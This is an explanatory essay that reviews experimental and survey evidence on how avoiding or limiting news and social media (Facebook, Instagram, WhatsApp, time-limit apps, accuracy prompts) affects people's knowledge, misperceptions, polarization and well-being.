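Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*, surveyed 26,000 people in Europe, Israel and the United States in 2022. Four questions tested general political knowledge, such as who led the United Nations. To measure misperceptions, the researchers used four statements about COVID-19 and climate change. They then compared people who used a source of political news most often with people who used it least:

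| Source of political news | Political knowledge of the heaviest users | Misperceptions of the heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 40% higher | 11% lower |
| Television | 8% higher | 26% lower |
| Social media | 21% lower | 14% higher |
| Messaging apps | 66% lower | 86% higher |

The exact percentages are hard to interpret because they come from a statistical model of knowledge, not a count of correct answers. In some countries the gap for messaging apps exceeded 100 percent, which would be impossible with a count. The direction of the differences is more informative, and it was fairly consistent. Heavier newspaper readers did not know significantly less in any country, and heavier viewers of television news did not hold significantly more misperceptions in any country. Van Aelst and colleagues cite earlier work by Damstra and colleagues (2023) that also linked traditional news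 to fewer misperceptions.

If the sources themselves caused these differences, the effect of avoiding the news would depend on what a person gave up. Someone who stopped reading newspapers but stayed in several political WhatsApp groups would be in the worst position. Someone who gave up both would lose a source of knowledge and a source of false beliefs.

The measure of misperceptions may exaggerate how misinformed news avoiders are. It runs from "certainly informed" to "certainly misinformed", with "don't know" in the middle. An avoider who answers "don't know" to every statement counts as more misinformed than a newspaper reader who gets them all right, even though the avoider holds no false beliefs. Television news could seem to protect against misperceptions partly because its viewers are less often unsure.

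The bigger difficulty is that people who follow the news differ from people who avoid it. Suppose the half of a country that is interested in politics answers 70 percent of questions correctly, and the other half answers 40 percent correctly. If 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second watch the news, viewers will average 64 percent and non-viewers 46 percent. This 18-point gap would appear even if nobody learned anything from the news.

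Van Aelst and colleagues adjusted for political interest, education, age, gender and ideology. But they measured most of these with a single question each, and two people who both call themselves "quite interested" in politics may differ a great deal. Adjustment also doesn't help if beliefs affect news habits. A person who becomes convinced that scientists are lying about vaccines might stop watching television news and join a Telegram group that agrees. The survey would then show a link between messaging apps and false beliefs, even though the belief came first. The researchers believe that the differences mainly reflect what people learn from the media, but they acknowledge that they cannot establish this from their data.

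People who say they avoid the news may still hear a lot of it. *How social media users get their news* (Gray, 2026) is an ethnographic study that followed Australian social media users over time. Self-described news avoiders in the study repeatedly came across major events through memes, hot takes, comment threads and posts calling somebody out. Gray asks whether such people are avoiding the news or only the news media.

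This supports the abstainers' claim that important news will reach them anyway, but these avoiders were still using social media. Someone who gives up both the news and Instagram loses the memes too. Even people who see the memes may learn from a joke that a minister has resigned but not why, and a joke about something that never happened looks much the same. Avoiders may therefore know about a major event but be wrong about the details.

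### Feeling better informed than one is

Critics of news on social media worry that brief exposure makes people feel better informed than they are. Someone who sees 30 headlines over breakfast may feel caught up on the news even if they couldn't explain any of the stories.

*I Feel Informed?* reports on a survey of 2,058 South Korean internet users, 1,264 of whom took part again a year later. People who more often came across news on social media by chance felt more knowledgeable about politics but did not do better on a quiz. They were also more likely to believe that important news would reach them even if they didn't look for it, which seemed to account for part of their confidence. Because the study relies on a survey, it cannot rule out that confident people notice or remember more of the news in their feeds.

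Altay and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their participants learned a little but did not feel better informed. This may be because they chose to follow specific news outlets, while the Koreans were describing news they had come across by chance. People who sign up for two news accounts may also realise how little of the news those accounts cover.

The news vacation also tests the illusion. If reading headlines every day makes people feel informed without teaching them much, then giving up the headlines should lower their confidence more than their knowledge. After a week, the American abstainers did not rate themselves as detectably less knowledgeable. However, many were still reading some news, and a sense of being well informed could take longer than a week to fade.

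If the illusion is real, it is one reason people who avoid the news and admit what they don't know may be less misled than people who rely on a feed to keep up.

### Which outlets people follow

Altay and colleagues picked news accounts that were generally trusted, reliable and nonpartisan, and ran their trial in two countries with strong public broadcasters. They warn that the approach depends on reliable outlets being present on the platform, which is not the case everywhere. Their results therefore apply only to people who add reliable reporting to their feeds.

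The instructions in Poland were closer to the second case. Participants had to consume more news, but they chose the outlets and could return to ones they already used. Those who had previously read mostly outlets that shared their politics gained less knowledge from the extra news than other participants, and may have lost a little. This effect was small and one of many the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance. But it is plausible that people learn less from more of the same partisan coverage than from a new source.

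The app seems to matter less than who is posting on it. In the 18-country survey, people who relied on messaging apps for political news had more misperceptions in every country, including France and Germany. But in the experiment in those two countries, Altay and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of following news on WhatsApp and on Instagram, though they could have missed a small one. A newspaper's WhatsApp channel is a very different source from a group chat where relatives forward rumours. People who want to see less false content may be able to leave such groups without giving up the app.

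Traditional outlets also vary. Van Aelst and colleagues conclude that people gain most from public broadcasters. They add that reputable journalists can spread falsehoods by reporting what politicians say, especially when they quote both sides without checking who is right. In the French and German trial, following the news did not significantly increase awareness of false stories, but those stories were older, so they are a weak test of whether news outlets help spread new rumours.

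Following the outlets also increased people's trust in them, in journalists and in the news in general. This was the trial's largest effect, about twice the size of the gain in knowledge. If readers had underrated a careful newspaper, trusting it more should help them believe true reports. However, Altay and colleagues did not test whether trust rises only when an outlet deserves it. If people come to trust an unreliable outlet in the same way, following it could make their beliefs less accurate.

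## Time limits, pauses and other partial barriers

Many people want to use social media less without quitting it. They set a daily limit on Instagram, or install an app that makes them wait before Instagram opens. Two experiments on WhatsApp tested whether barriers like these make people's beliefs more accurate. Participants came across fewer rumours during election campaigns, but they also saw less real news, and on average their beliefs became no more accurate. Trials of publicly available pause and time-limit apps have mostly measured screen time and mood, not beliefs.

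### How a small barrier could help

Time limits and pauses do not sort true claims from false ones, but the argument for them is that people will not cut back evenly. Someone with a question for their sister will open WhatsApp even if it takes ten seconds longer, but someone who is bored in a queue may not bother. If what people see when they are bored is less reliable than what they see when they are looking for something, these barriers will remove a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones.

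In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song explain why even a brief delay might be enough. If temptation fades quickly, people deciding whether to use Instagram in two minutes will feel less tempted than if they could open it now, so their choice will be closer to the one they would have made in advance. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 percent of social media use among participants in their experiment, or 48 minutes a day. A well-designed barrier could in principle remove that much use without preventing any that people had planned.

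In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, a 2025 talk on the larger WhatsApp experiment, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues add reasons specific to messaging apps. Anonymous rumours often spread there as pictures and videos, so blocking those formats should block many rumours. People with little time may also choose more carefully what to open, and may answer friends and family first and neglect large groups, where they mostly come across political content without looking for it.

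Even if all this is right, friction can still prevent more true beliefs than false ones. Suppose a person sees 60 claims a day. They looked for 20 of them, of which 2 percent are false, and came across the other 40 while scrolling out of boredom, of which 8 percent are false. The false share is then 6 percent, and a barrier that removes 30 of the claims they see when bored lowers it to 4 percent. But at the acceptance rates used earlier (60 percent for true claims and 30 percent for false ones), the person forms about 0.7 fewer false beliefs a day and 16.6 fewer true ones. The barrier would help only if a false belief counted at least 23 times as much as a true one, or if the person spent the time on something more informative. Many of the missing claims would be repeats, so the real loss is probably smaller.

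Some people also come across news while scrolling aimlessly, as Arceneaux and colleagues suggested about Facebook, so a barrier that discourages such scrolling makes them miss some true stories too.

### Three weeks without pictures, video or audio

WhatsApp is hard to study by deactivation. In many countries people depend on it for work and family life, so the few who would agree to give it up would not be typical users. It also has no ranked feed. Content spreads when users forward it, and the most viral items are pictures, videos and voice recordings that don't show who made them.

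Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, therefore restricted only those formats. Before Brazil's 2022 presidential election, they paid people to switch off WhatsApp's automatic downloads for three weeks and not to tap on any picture, video or recording. Text messages still arrived. Ventura (2024), in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, reports that the researchers found participants through Facebook adverts and enrolled 773 of the 1,135 people they invited. The control group avoided media for only three days. Participants sent weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage records, which would show whether they had been downloading media.

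After the election, participants looked at four true headlines from mainstream outlets and four false rumours that fact-checkers had covered that month. They said whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought it was true.

People who had avoided media on WhatsApp recalled fewer of the rumours, by 0.38 SD, and fewer of the true stories, though that drop was considerably smaller. Removing reshared posts on Facebook worked less well, because it cut political news more than it cut content from untrustworthy sources. The format of a WhatsApp message seems to be a rough guide to its reliability.

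However, the two groups did not differ detectably in how much they believed the rumours. One reason may be that most people who hear a rumour don't believe it. Suppose the barrier keeps a person from hearing 11 of every 100 rumours, and hearing a rumour raises their chance of believing it from 20 to 30 percent. They will believe only about one fewer of the 100.

This trial could not have detected a difference that small. With 773 people in two equal groups, the 95 percent interval for a simple comparison would extend about 0.14 SD on either side of the estimate. Ventura and Tucker (2025) themselves describe the study as low-powered in *Deactivation Experiments*, meaning it could easily miss a modest effect. The result is compatible with either a gain or a loss of 0.042 SD, the size of the possible improvement in fact knowledge among people who quit Facebook in 2020.

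The fall in recall may also be somewhat exaggerated. Someone who has spent three weeks avoiding videos may assume they haven't seen a story even if they have. But that assumption would lower recall of true stories too, so it doesn't easily explain why recall of rumours fell further.

### Heavy and light receivers of political content

The average combined opposite effects in two groups of users. People who had reported receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became significantly worse.

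If this is right, advice to cut back should depend on what a person's chats contain. Someone in five political groups may often receive doctored photographs and lose little of value by cutting back. But if a person gets only one political video a week, cutting back may remove one of their few sources of information about the campaign and make them less able to judge whether a rumour is plausible.

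This result is tentative, though, because the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance, according to Ventura's 2024 talk, and each group was only part of an already small sample. The gain and the loss are also not independent evidence. When the average effect is close to zero, a gain in one group has to come with a loss in another, so a chance improvement among heavy receivers would by itself have made the others look worse.

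An experiment in India somewhat supports the idea that people who see little political content can benefit from more of it. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited people in Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties. Joining a group increased their political knowledge and made them better at telling true news from false. It also moved their political preferences toward the party that ran the group. Although the groups were partisan, their members learned more than they were misled, at least on the news Carney asked about.

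### Media limits and time caps in three countries

The Brazilian team and new collaborators then ran a larger experiment before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. Some participants avoided pictures, video and audio, as in the first study, while others limited their total time on WhatsApp. The paper, also called *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, gives the limit as 10 minutes a day, as did Ventura's 2024 talk. The slides by Majumdar and colleagues give five, but the paper is the more reliable source.

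| | Brazil, 2022 | India, South Africa and Brazil, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who enrolled | 773 | 2,426 |
| Barrier | No pictures, video or audio | No pictures, video or audio, or a 10-minute daily limit |
| Length | Three weeks | Four weeks |
| Recall of false rumours | Down by 0.38 SD | Down |
| Recall of true news | Down, but by less | Down |
| Accuracy of beliefs | No significant change | No significant change |

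Each barrier had its own control group, which followed the same rule for only three days, a month before the election. Everyone could earn $15 for completing surveys and uploading weekly screenshots, and people in the treatment groups could earn another $45 for keeping to the rule. The study was completed by 2,220 people: 653 in India, 742 in South Africa and 825 in Brazil.

Participants who limited their WhatsApp use saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also kept up less well with political news. Majumdar and colleagues had expected them to get better at telling true headlines from false ones, partly because they would use the app more deliberately. Participants may have chosen more carefully what to open, but their judgement of headlines did not detectably improve.

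Each person judged four true and four false headlines, and the score was the number they got right. As with Ruth and Tom, believing fewer false headlines could therefore have been offset by believing fewer true ones.

The larger sample makes the null result more informative than the one from 2022. Combining both barriers and comparing them with both control groups should give a 95 percent interval that extends about 0.08 SD on either side of the estimate, or about 0.12 SD for either barrier alone. An improvement of 0.2 SD would almost certainly have shown up, but one of 0.04 SD would probably not.

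People who limited WhatsApp also spent more time on offline activities, which may benefit them in other ways but are unlikely to replace the political news they missed.

For someone who normally spends an hour a day on WhatsApp, a limit of 10 minutes a day is closer to quitting than to the mild restriction most people have in mind, and few would keep to it for a month without being paid. If a limit this strict did not measurably improve beliefs, a limit of 45 minutes probably won't either, although people should miss less news.

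The 23-country trial by Rathje and colleagues should estimate that drawback more precisely, with an interval about half as wide as the one for both WhatsApp barriers combined.

### Apps that pause, limit or block

The WhatsApp experiments relied on payments and weekly checks. People cutting back on their own are more likely to install an app that adds time limits or pauses, and several trials have tested whether such apps reduce use.

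One Sec adds a short breathing pause before another app opens, then asks people whether they still want to open it. Grüning and colleagues (2023) found that users closed the other app in about 36 percent of attempts. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* also describes a field study in which One Sec significantly reduced Instagram use and increased people's sense of control without notably frustrating them.

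Time limits work differently, because they interrupt someone who is already using an app. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their phone use. They gave a randomly chosen group the option to set a daily limit for each app, which would take effect the next day. Nobody had to use it, but 89 percent did. Over 12 weeks, the group with the option spent 22 minutes a day less on social media than the control group, a fall of 16 percent. (The researchers' definition of social media also included YouTube and web browsers, so some of the lost time may have been spent reading news sites.)

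People can usually dismiss the limits built into most phones straight away, which makes those limits easy to ignore. But limits they cannot change may lead them to delete the app. The researchers therefore let some people extend their limit as soon as they reached it, made some wait two, five or 20 minutes, and did not let others extend it at all. The researchers are still studying which version works best.

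In the same experiment, the researchers also paid some participants for three weeks to use social media less, at $2.50 for every hour they cut. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using less for a few weeks seems to weaken the habit, so a temporary barrier may have some lasting effect.

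Some barriers lose their effect sooner. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* describes an experiment with gentle reminders and built-in iPhone settings that people could easily switch off. Their old habits began to return after a few days. In the 2020 experiment, the effect of the limits held steady for months, but the researchers had guided participants through setting them. The researchers expect that participants would have cut back less if they had simply been offered the feature.

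Another app, Wellspent, lets people set limits on the social media apps they find most troublesome. When they reach a limit, a full-screen message encourages them to stop. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, people who used Wellspent spent significantly less time on those apps than a control group, but they did not become more confident that they could control their use.

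Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger barrier. They asked people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. People could still call, text and use any computers they owned. Average phone use fell by about half, from 314 to 161 minutes a day.

These trials measured phone use and outcomes such as addiction, attention and well-being, but not what people knew about the news or whether they believed rumours. The same is true of more recent research on young adults. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) describes three studies in which researchers asked some of 644 iPhone users under 30 to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day. The outcomes it lists include depression, loneliness and life satisfaction, but not knowledge.

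A rough estimate of the effect on beliefs has to come from the deactivation experiments. Giving up about 43 minutes of Facebook a day in 2020 lowered people's news knowledge by 0.098 SD. If the effects are proportional to time, cutting 22 minutes would lower news knowledge by about 0.05 SD and might raise fact knowledge by about 0.02 SD. The actual loss of news knowledge could be smaller, since people who set their own limits probably cut their least useful minutes first. An ordinary time limit therefore seems likely to change the accuracy of people's beliefs very little in either direction.

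Where people put a barrier may matter more than how many minutes it saves. Someone who sees most of their rumours on one app could add a pause only to that app and leave their newspaper's app unrestricted, which would make friction work more like critical ignoring. *Citizens Versus the Internet* suggests a related tool, a browser add-on that shows people whether their reading is as balanced as they want it to be. This would give feedback on what people read instead of how long they spend online, though a balanced set of sources is not necessarily accurate.

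### Asking people to stop and judge

A pause before Instagram opens can't help people judge a headline, because they haven't seen one yet. Other barriers appear later, when people are looking at a claim or deciding whether to share it.

The best-studied example is the accuracy prompt, a question or reminder that gets people thinking about whether news is true. The idea is that people sometimes share false stories they could have recognized as false, because they are not thinking about accuracy. Pfänder and Altay similarly argue, based on their meta-analysis, that it may be more useful to prompt people to use the ability they already have, or to change their incentives, than to teach them to spot false news.

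*Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* reports a test with 1,524 American social media users. Some first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline. Everyone then scrolled through an imitation feed that mixed true news, false news and ordinary social posts, and could like or share any of them.

The prompt increased sharing of true news relative to false news by 1.7 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 3.5 points, so this is weak evidence on its own, but earlier studies had found similar effects. People who saw the prompt shared 8.8 percent fewer false stories than the control group. The prompt had no detectable effect on which news stories people liked or how they responded to social posts.

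A third group saw the same prompt and purple borders around every news post. Their sharing improved by a similar amount, but mainly because they shared more true news. The borders drew attention away from friends' posts and toward news, and people became more likely to share or like both true and false news.

Another approach is to have people explain how they know a headline is true or false before deciding whether to share it. Lisa Fazio tested this in 2020 and found that people who paused to explain were less willing to share false headlines. Explaining takes more effort than answering one question at the start of a session, so platforms would probably find it harder to get users to do it for every story.

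These experiments measured sharing, which is a poor guide to belief. In the imitation feed, people shared false news more often than true news, but they probably didn't believe it more. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* cites findings that people sometimes share headlines they have correctly judged false. A prompt could therefore change what someone shares without changing their beliefs.

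Less sharing should still protect other people. If a rumour has to pass through three people to reach Ruth, and a prompt makes each of them 8.8 percent less likely to share it, the chance that it reaches her by that route falls by about 24 percent (1 − 0.912³). This assumes the prompt keeps working on everyone, which may be too optimistic. The platform would also have to prompt all of Ruth's contacts, so she cannot get this protection by changing settings on her own phone.

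There is some evidence that reflection also affects belief. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* cites experiments in which encouraging people to think briefly made their judgements more accurate, mainly because they believed less of the false content. A barrier that works this way could improve discernment without reducing the amount of news people see. But outside an experiment, with no researcher to prompt them, people would have to remember to stop and think about a claim before knowing that anything was wrong with it.

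## Effects on polarization and well-being

Far more trials have tested whether people feel better after leaving social media than whether they know more. On average, people feel slightly better. The evidence that leaving makes them less polarized is weaker. In one trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who quit Facebook came to think worse of other ethnic groups.

### What these outcomes have to do with accuracy

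Two people's beliefs can move closer together without becoming more accurate overall. Suppose crime has fallen by 10 percent. Ruth believes this, while Tom believes crime has risen by 10 percent. If both come to think it hasn't changed, they now agree, but their total error is still 20 points, because Ruth's has grown from 0 to 10 and Tom's has shrunk from 20 to 10. On questions of value, such as how generous unemployment benefits should be, there may be no fact to get right.

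Polarization bears more directly on accuracy when people are wrong about their opponents. A Republican who thinks most Democrats want to abolish the police is making a factual error, and posts that show the other side at its worst could encourage that error. But in the 2020 election study, Allcott and colleagues found that quitting Facebook had no detectable effect on perceived polarization or on how much smarter people thought their own party was than the other. In the 2018 midterm study, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' factual beliefs about current events shrank slightly among people who quit, but this could be due to chance. The Americans who took a week's break from the news came to see society as a little less divided.

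People may confuse feeling better with thinking more clearly. About 80 percent of those who quit Facebook for a 2018 experiment by Allcott and colleagues said it had been good for them, although on average they knew less about the news than people who had stayed. Many probably understood what they were giving up, since they were also more likely than the control group to agree that Facebook helps people follow the news. Their satisfaction is good evidence that they enjoyed the break, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs became more accurate.

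### Polarization in the United States and France

The best evidence that quitting reduces polarization comes from the 2018 study, in which issue polarization fell by 0.10 SD. The opinions of the average Democrat and the average Republican were 1.47 SD apart in the control group and 1.35 SD apart among people who had quit, or about 8 percent closer. Supporters of both parties moved toward the centre, most of all on racial bias in policing and on whether Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference was biased. Both questions are partly factual, so if one party was already closer to the truth, some of its supporters may have become less accurate.

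In the same study, affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, a change that was not statistically significant. An overall index of polarization fell by 0.16 SD, but it includes how often people saw news that favoured their own side, which can fall when someone leaves Facebook even if their opinions stay the same. Without this component, the fall in the index is no longer significant (p = 0.09).

The 2020 study had more than ten times as many Facebook users and did not find the same effect:

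| Study | Issue polarization | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | −0.10 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Facebook, 2020 | No significant change; effects beyond 0.04 SD ruled out | −0.031 SD (not significant) |
| Instagram, 2020 | No significant change; effects beyond 0.04 SD ruled out | −0.030 SD (not significant) |

Even if the 2020 estimates for affective polarization are right, they are small. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so quitting Facebook for five weeks would undo about 18 months of that growth.

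Allcott and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different results on issue polarization. News and opinion about a presidential election come from so many places that leaving one platform makes little difference, and the two studies asked about different issues. The choice of issues can't be the whole explanation, because the 2020 survey also asked about policing, one of the topics with the largest changes in 2018. The presidential election is a plausible reason, but testing it would take a large trial in a politically quieter year. The 2018 study may also have overestimated a small effect, as smaller trials often do.

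The 2020 average also seems to combine opposite changes in the two parties. Quitting Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seemed to reduce it among strong Republicans, though the Republican change was not significant. Both changes would occur if the two groups' opinions moved slightly toward Democratic positions, which would leave the groups equally far apart. Such a shift also fits the finding that people who quit were less likely to believe three false claims that hurt Joe Biden.

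Trials before two later presidential elections did not reproduce the 2018 result. In France in 2022, Arceneaux and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards their most and least preferred parties, and towards citizens with and without North African or other African immigrant backgrounds. Quitting Facebook had almost no effect on the gap in warmth between the parties or between the groups of citizens. The data were about 7 to 17 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the kind of effect they tested for. In the United States in 2024, researchers offered half of 4,971 people an incentive to leave Facebook for the two weeks before the election. In *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*, Zengin reports little evidence that Facebook does dramatic damage.

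These breaks lasted between two and five weeks. Someone who has disliked the other party for 20 years is unlikely to change their mind in a month, and Facebook could still have contributed to that dislike over a decade. But a short break probably won't make a person more moderate.

### Bosnia and Cyprus

People in Bosnia and Herzegovina are divided more by ethnicity than by party. The main ethnic groups, Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats, were at war in the 1990s. In *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) asked about half of their participants to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019. They chose the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide because people argue about the war more than usual then. All participants followed at least one news or political page on Facebook and hardly ever used Twitter or Reddit.

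People who quit had a lower regard for other ethnic groups than the control group did, by 0.24 SD. The researchers had expected quitting to make people friendlier towards those groups. The measure combined five questions, including how warmly people felt towards the other groups and how willing they were to cooperate with them. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.45 to −0.03, so the effect could be large or almost nothing.

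People who quit also scored 0.27 SD lower on a quiz of eight true and false headlines, partly because they answered "unsure" more often, on 3.6 headlines compared with 3.3 in the control group. They had become less informed, but they didn't necessarily believe more false news.

The most likely explanation for the worse attitudes is whom people spent their time with. In *How Do Social Media Influence Ethnic Polarization*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, co-author Joshua Tucker says that people who had quit most often reported spending more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone is a Serb, a Serb who does this will hear about the war mostly from other Serbs. Facebook may have been one of the few places to come across a Bosniak's view of it.

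To test this, Asimovic and colleagues used census data to divide participants' towns into more and less ethnically mixed halves. Quitting clearly worsened attitudes in the less mixed towns and had no effect in the more mixed ones. This held for all three measures of diversity they used. They also checked whether news on Facebook had promoted reconciliation that week, which could have made people who stayed friendlier, but most of the articles they examined emphasised divisions between the groups.

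However, the researchers thought of the comparison between towns only after seeing the main result, and each half contained fewer than 180 people. Dropout after participants learned their group was also uneven: about 75 percent of those told to stay on Facebook finished the study, compared with 60 percent of those told to leave. The people who finished were similar across the two groups in most recorded ways. But if people with many friends in other ethnic groups were less willing to give up Facebook, their absence from the group that quit would make quitting look more harmful than it was.

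The team then repeated the experiment in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) found no detectable overall effect on attitudes towards the other group. Among people who took part in 2021, the effect depended on how mixed their offline contacts were, as in Bosnia. Only in this group was there some evidence that people who quit Facebook knew less about current news.

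The average harm in Bosnia may therefore be specific to that country or that week, or due to chance. The idea that offline contacts matter has more support, because the pattern appeared in both countries, though only in part of the Cypriot sample. People who leave a platform rely more on the people around them instead for their picture of other groups, and the accuracy of that picture depends on who those people are.

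### How much better people feel

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of mood. The trial used the same participants as the 2020 election study, but it was not published in a journal until November 2026. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. Quitting Facebook improved their combined score by 0.060 SD, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result does not meet the study's standard for statistical significance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

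Allcott and colleagues put these numbers in context in a 2025 working paper of the same name. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. On the question about happiness, the effect was equivalent to one person in 19 answering "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, so quitting Facebook did about 22 percent as much good and quitting Instagram about 15 percent.

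Facebook users aged 35 and over seemed to benefit more than younger ones. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 seemed to benefit most, with a gain of 0.111 SD. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so these results are less certain than the averages.

Less time on the phone can't explain much of the improvement. People who quit Facebook spent only nine fewer minutes a day on phone apps in total, and people who quit Instagram showed no clear reduction. They mostly switched to other apps, which suggests that those apps were slightly better for their mood. Politics does not seem to be the main reason either, because the benefit was not significantly larger for people who were more politically active. Someone who feels worse because of Facebook may therefore not need to avoid the news to feel better.

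The 2018 study found that overall well-being improved slightly more, by 0.09 SD. But participants' answers to text messages asking how they felt during the experiment showed no significant change. People may notice an improvement more when they look back over a month than when they are asked how they feel at a given moment. They may also report feeling better because they expect a break to be good for them, although the researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

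Social media looks more harmful in surveys that simply compare heavy and light users than it does in experiments. When Allcott and colleagues analysed their 2018 data this way, the link between Facebook use and low well-being was about 0.23 SD, more than twice the effect they found by experiment. One likely reason is that people who are already lonely or depressed spend more time on Facebook.

### Why the reviews disagree

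Three recent reviews combined the results of many trials and reached different conclusions. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered people who gave up social media completely for a time. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026, preprint) also included people who only limited their use.

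| Review | Studies | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* | 10 | 4,674 | No significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Well-being improved by 0.17 SD |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | Depression improved by 0.22 SD, anxiety by 0.19 SD and well-being by 0.36 SD |

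The reviews disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. A person can have fewer symptoms of depression without becoming more satisfied with life. The kind of restriction probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, since Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference between kinds. Giving up social media altogether may still have drawbacks, such as losing touch with friends, that a daily limit does not.

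Small trials are a bigger problem. The trials in Burnell's review had an average of about 170 participants. With two groups of 85, the 95 percent interval for a simple comparison extends about 0.3 SD on either side of the estimate, so an estimate has to be about that large to be statistically significant. That is five times the effect of quitting Facebook in 2020. If researchers and journals are more likely to publish significant results, the published trials will exaggerate the benefit. Estimates from small trials also vary widely. Among the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues found of breaks lasting at least a week, the estimated improvement was 0.02 SD in one trial with 151 participants and 0.47 SD in another with 140. The average across the seven, weighted by precision, was 0.11 SD.

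The usual way of combining trials can make this worse. When results differ greatly, reviewers generally assume that the true effect varies from trial to trial, so they weight the trials more evenly. The Facebook part of the 2020 study, which 17,802 people finished, would count about 100 times as much as a trial with 173 people if the true effect were the same everywhere, but only about 1.6 times as much if true effects varied with an SD of 0.2. None of the three reviews can include the Facebook trial, because it had more participants than any of them had in total.

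The participants also differed. Those in Burnell's review were 23 years old on average and 70 percent were women, while most trials in the 2026 preprint involved college-age people. The larger effects may be partly real for that group, given how young women responded to quitting Instagram. Even so, the preprint goes too far in estimating that a short-term worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. That estimate assumes people everywhere would respond like the participants in small trials, most of which lasted one to three weeks.

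Participants in all of these trials also knew whether they had given up social media. Someone who believes a break is healthy may report feeling better for that reason alone. Both groups in the 2020 study had to quit for at least a week, which should have reduced this problem, but many smaller trials compared people on a break with people who carried on as usual. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, an earlier review, rated 22 of its 23 studies as low quality, largely because of selection bias and participants' knowledge of which group they were in.

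### Detox studies without a control group

The largest effects come from studies without a comparison group. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, November 2025), a widely cited example, followed 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them a week-long break from Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and X. The 295 who accepted reported 25 percent fewer symptoms of depression afterwards, 16 percent fewer of anxiety and 15 percent fewer of insomnia. These reductions were between 0.37 and 0.44 standard deviations, six or seven times the effect of quitting Facebook in 2020.

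Some of the improvement may be real, but a comparison of the same people before and after can't show how much. People may accept a break because they are having a bad month, and many of them would have felt better a week later anyway. They also chose the break, so they probably expected it to help. The participants' total screen time did not fall, so they presumably replaced the five apps with something else.

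For *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, Schwarz and colleagues asked some people to give up Instagram for a week. Those people's mood and self-esteem improved and they had fewer symptoms of depression, but people who kept using Instagram improved by about as much. Comparing only the first group before and after the week would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the break.

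The error can also go in the opposite direction. In the 2020 study, the control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than in September. If the researchers had only compared people before and after they quit, they might well have concluded that leaving Facebook had no effect on their mood or slightly worsened it.

### Feeling better and knowing less

In the trials that measured both outcomes, people who quit Facebook tended to gain a little in mood and lose somewhat more in news knowledge:

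| Trial | Change in mood or well-being | Change in news knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, United States, 2018 | +0.09 SD | −0.19 SD |
| Facebook, Bosnia, 2019 | +0.18 SD (not significant) | −0.27 SD |
| Facebook, United States, 2020 | +0.060 SD | −0.098 SD |
| Instagram, United States, 2020 | +0.041 SD (not significant) | No detectable change in overall knowledge |

In Bosnia, anxiety on its own fell by 0.37 SD, which was significant, and people who quit Facebook in Cyprus also became less anxious.

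The numbers in the last column are larger, but they do not show that quitting does more harm than good, because there is no common scale for weighing a standard deviation of mood against a standard deviation of quiz scores. Someone who feels calmer benefits every day, while someone who has not heard that Amy Coney Barrett joined the Supreme Court may never notice the gap. A person who wants to feel better can reasonably accept knowing less about the news, but the improvement in mood does not help someone whose only aim is to hold more accurate beliefs.

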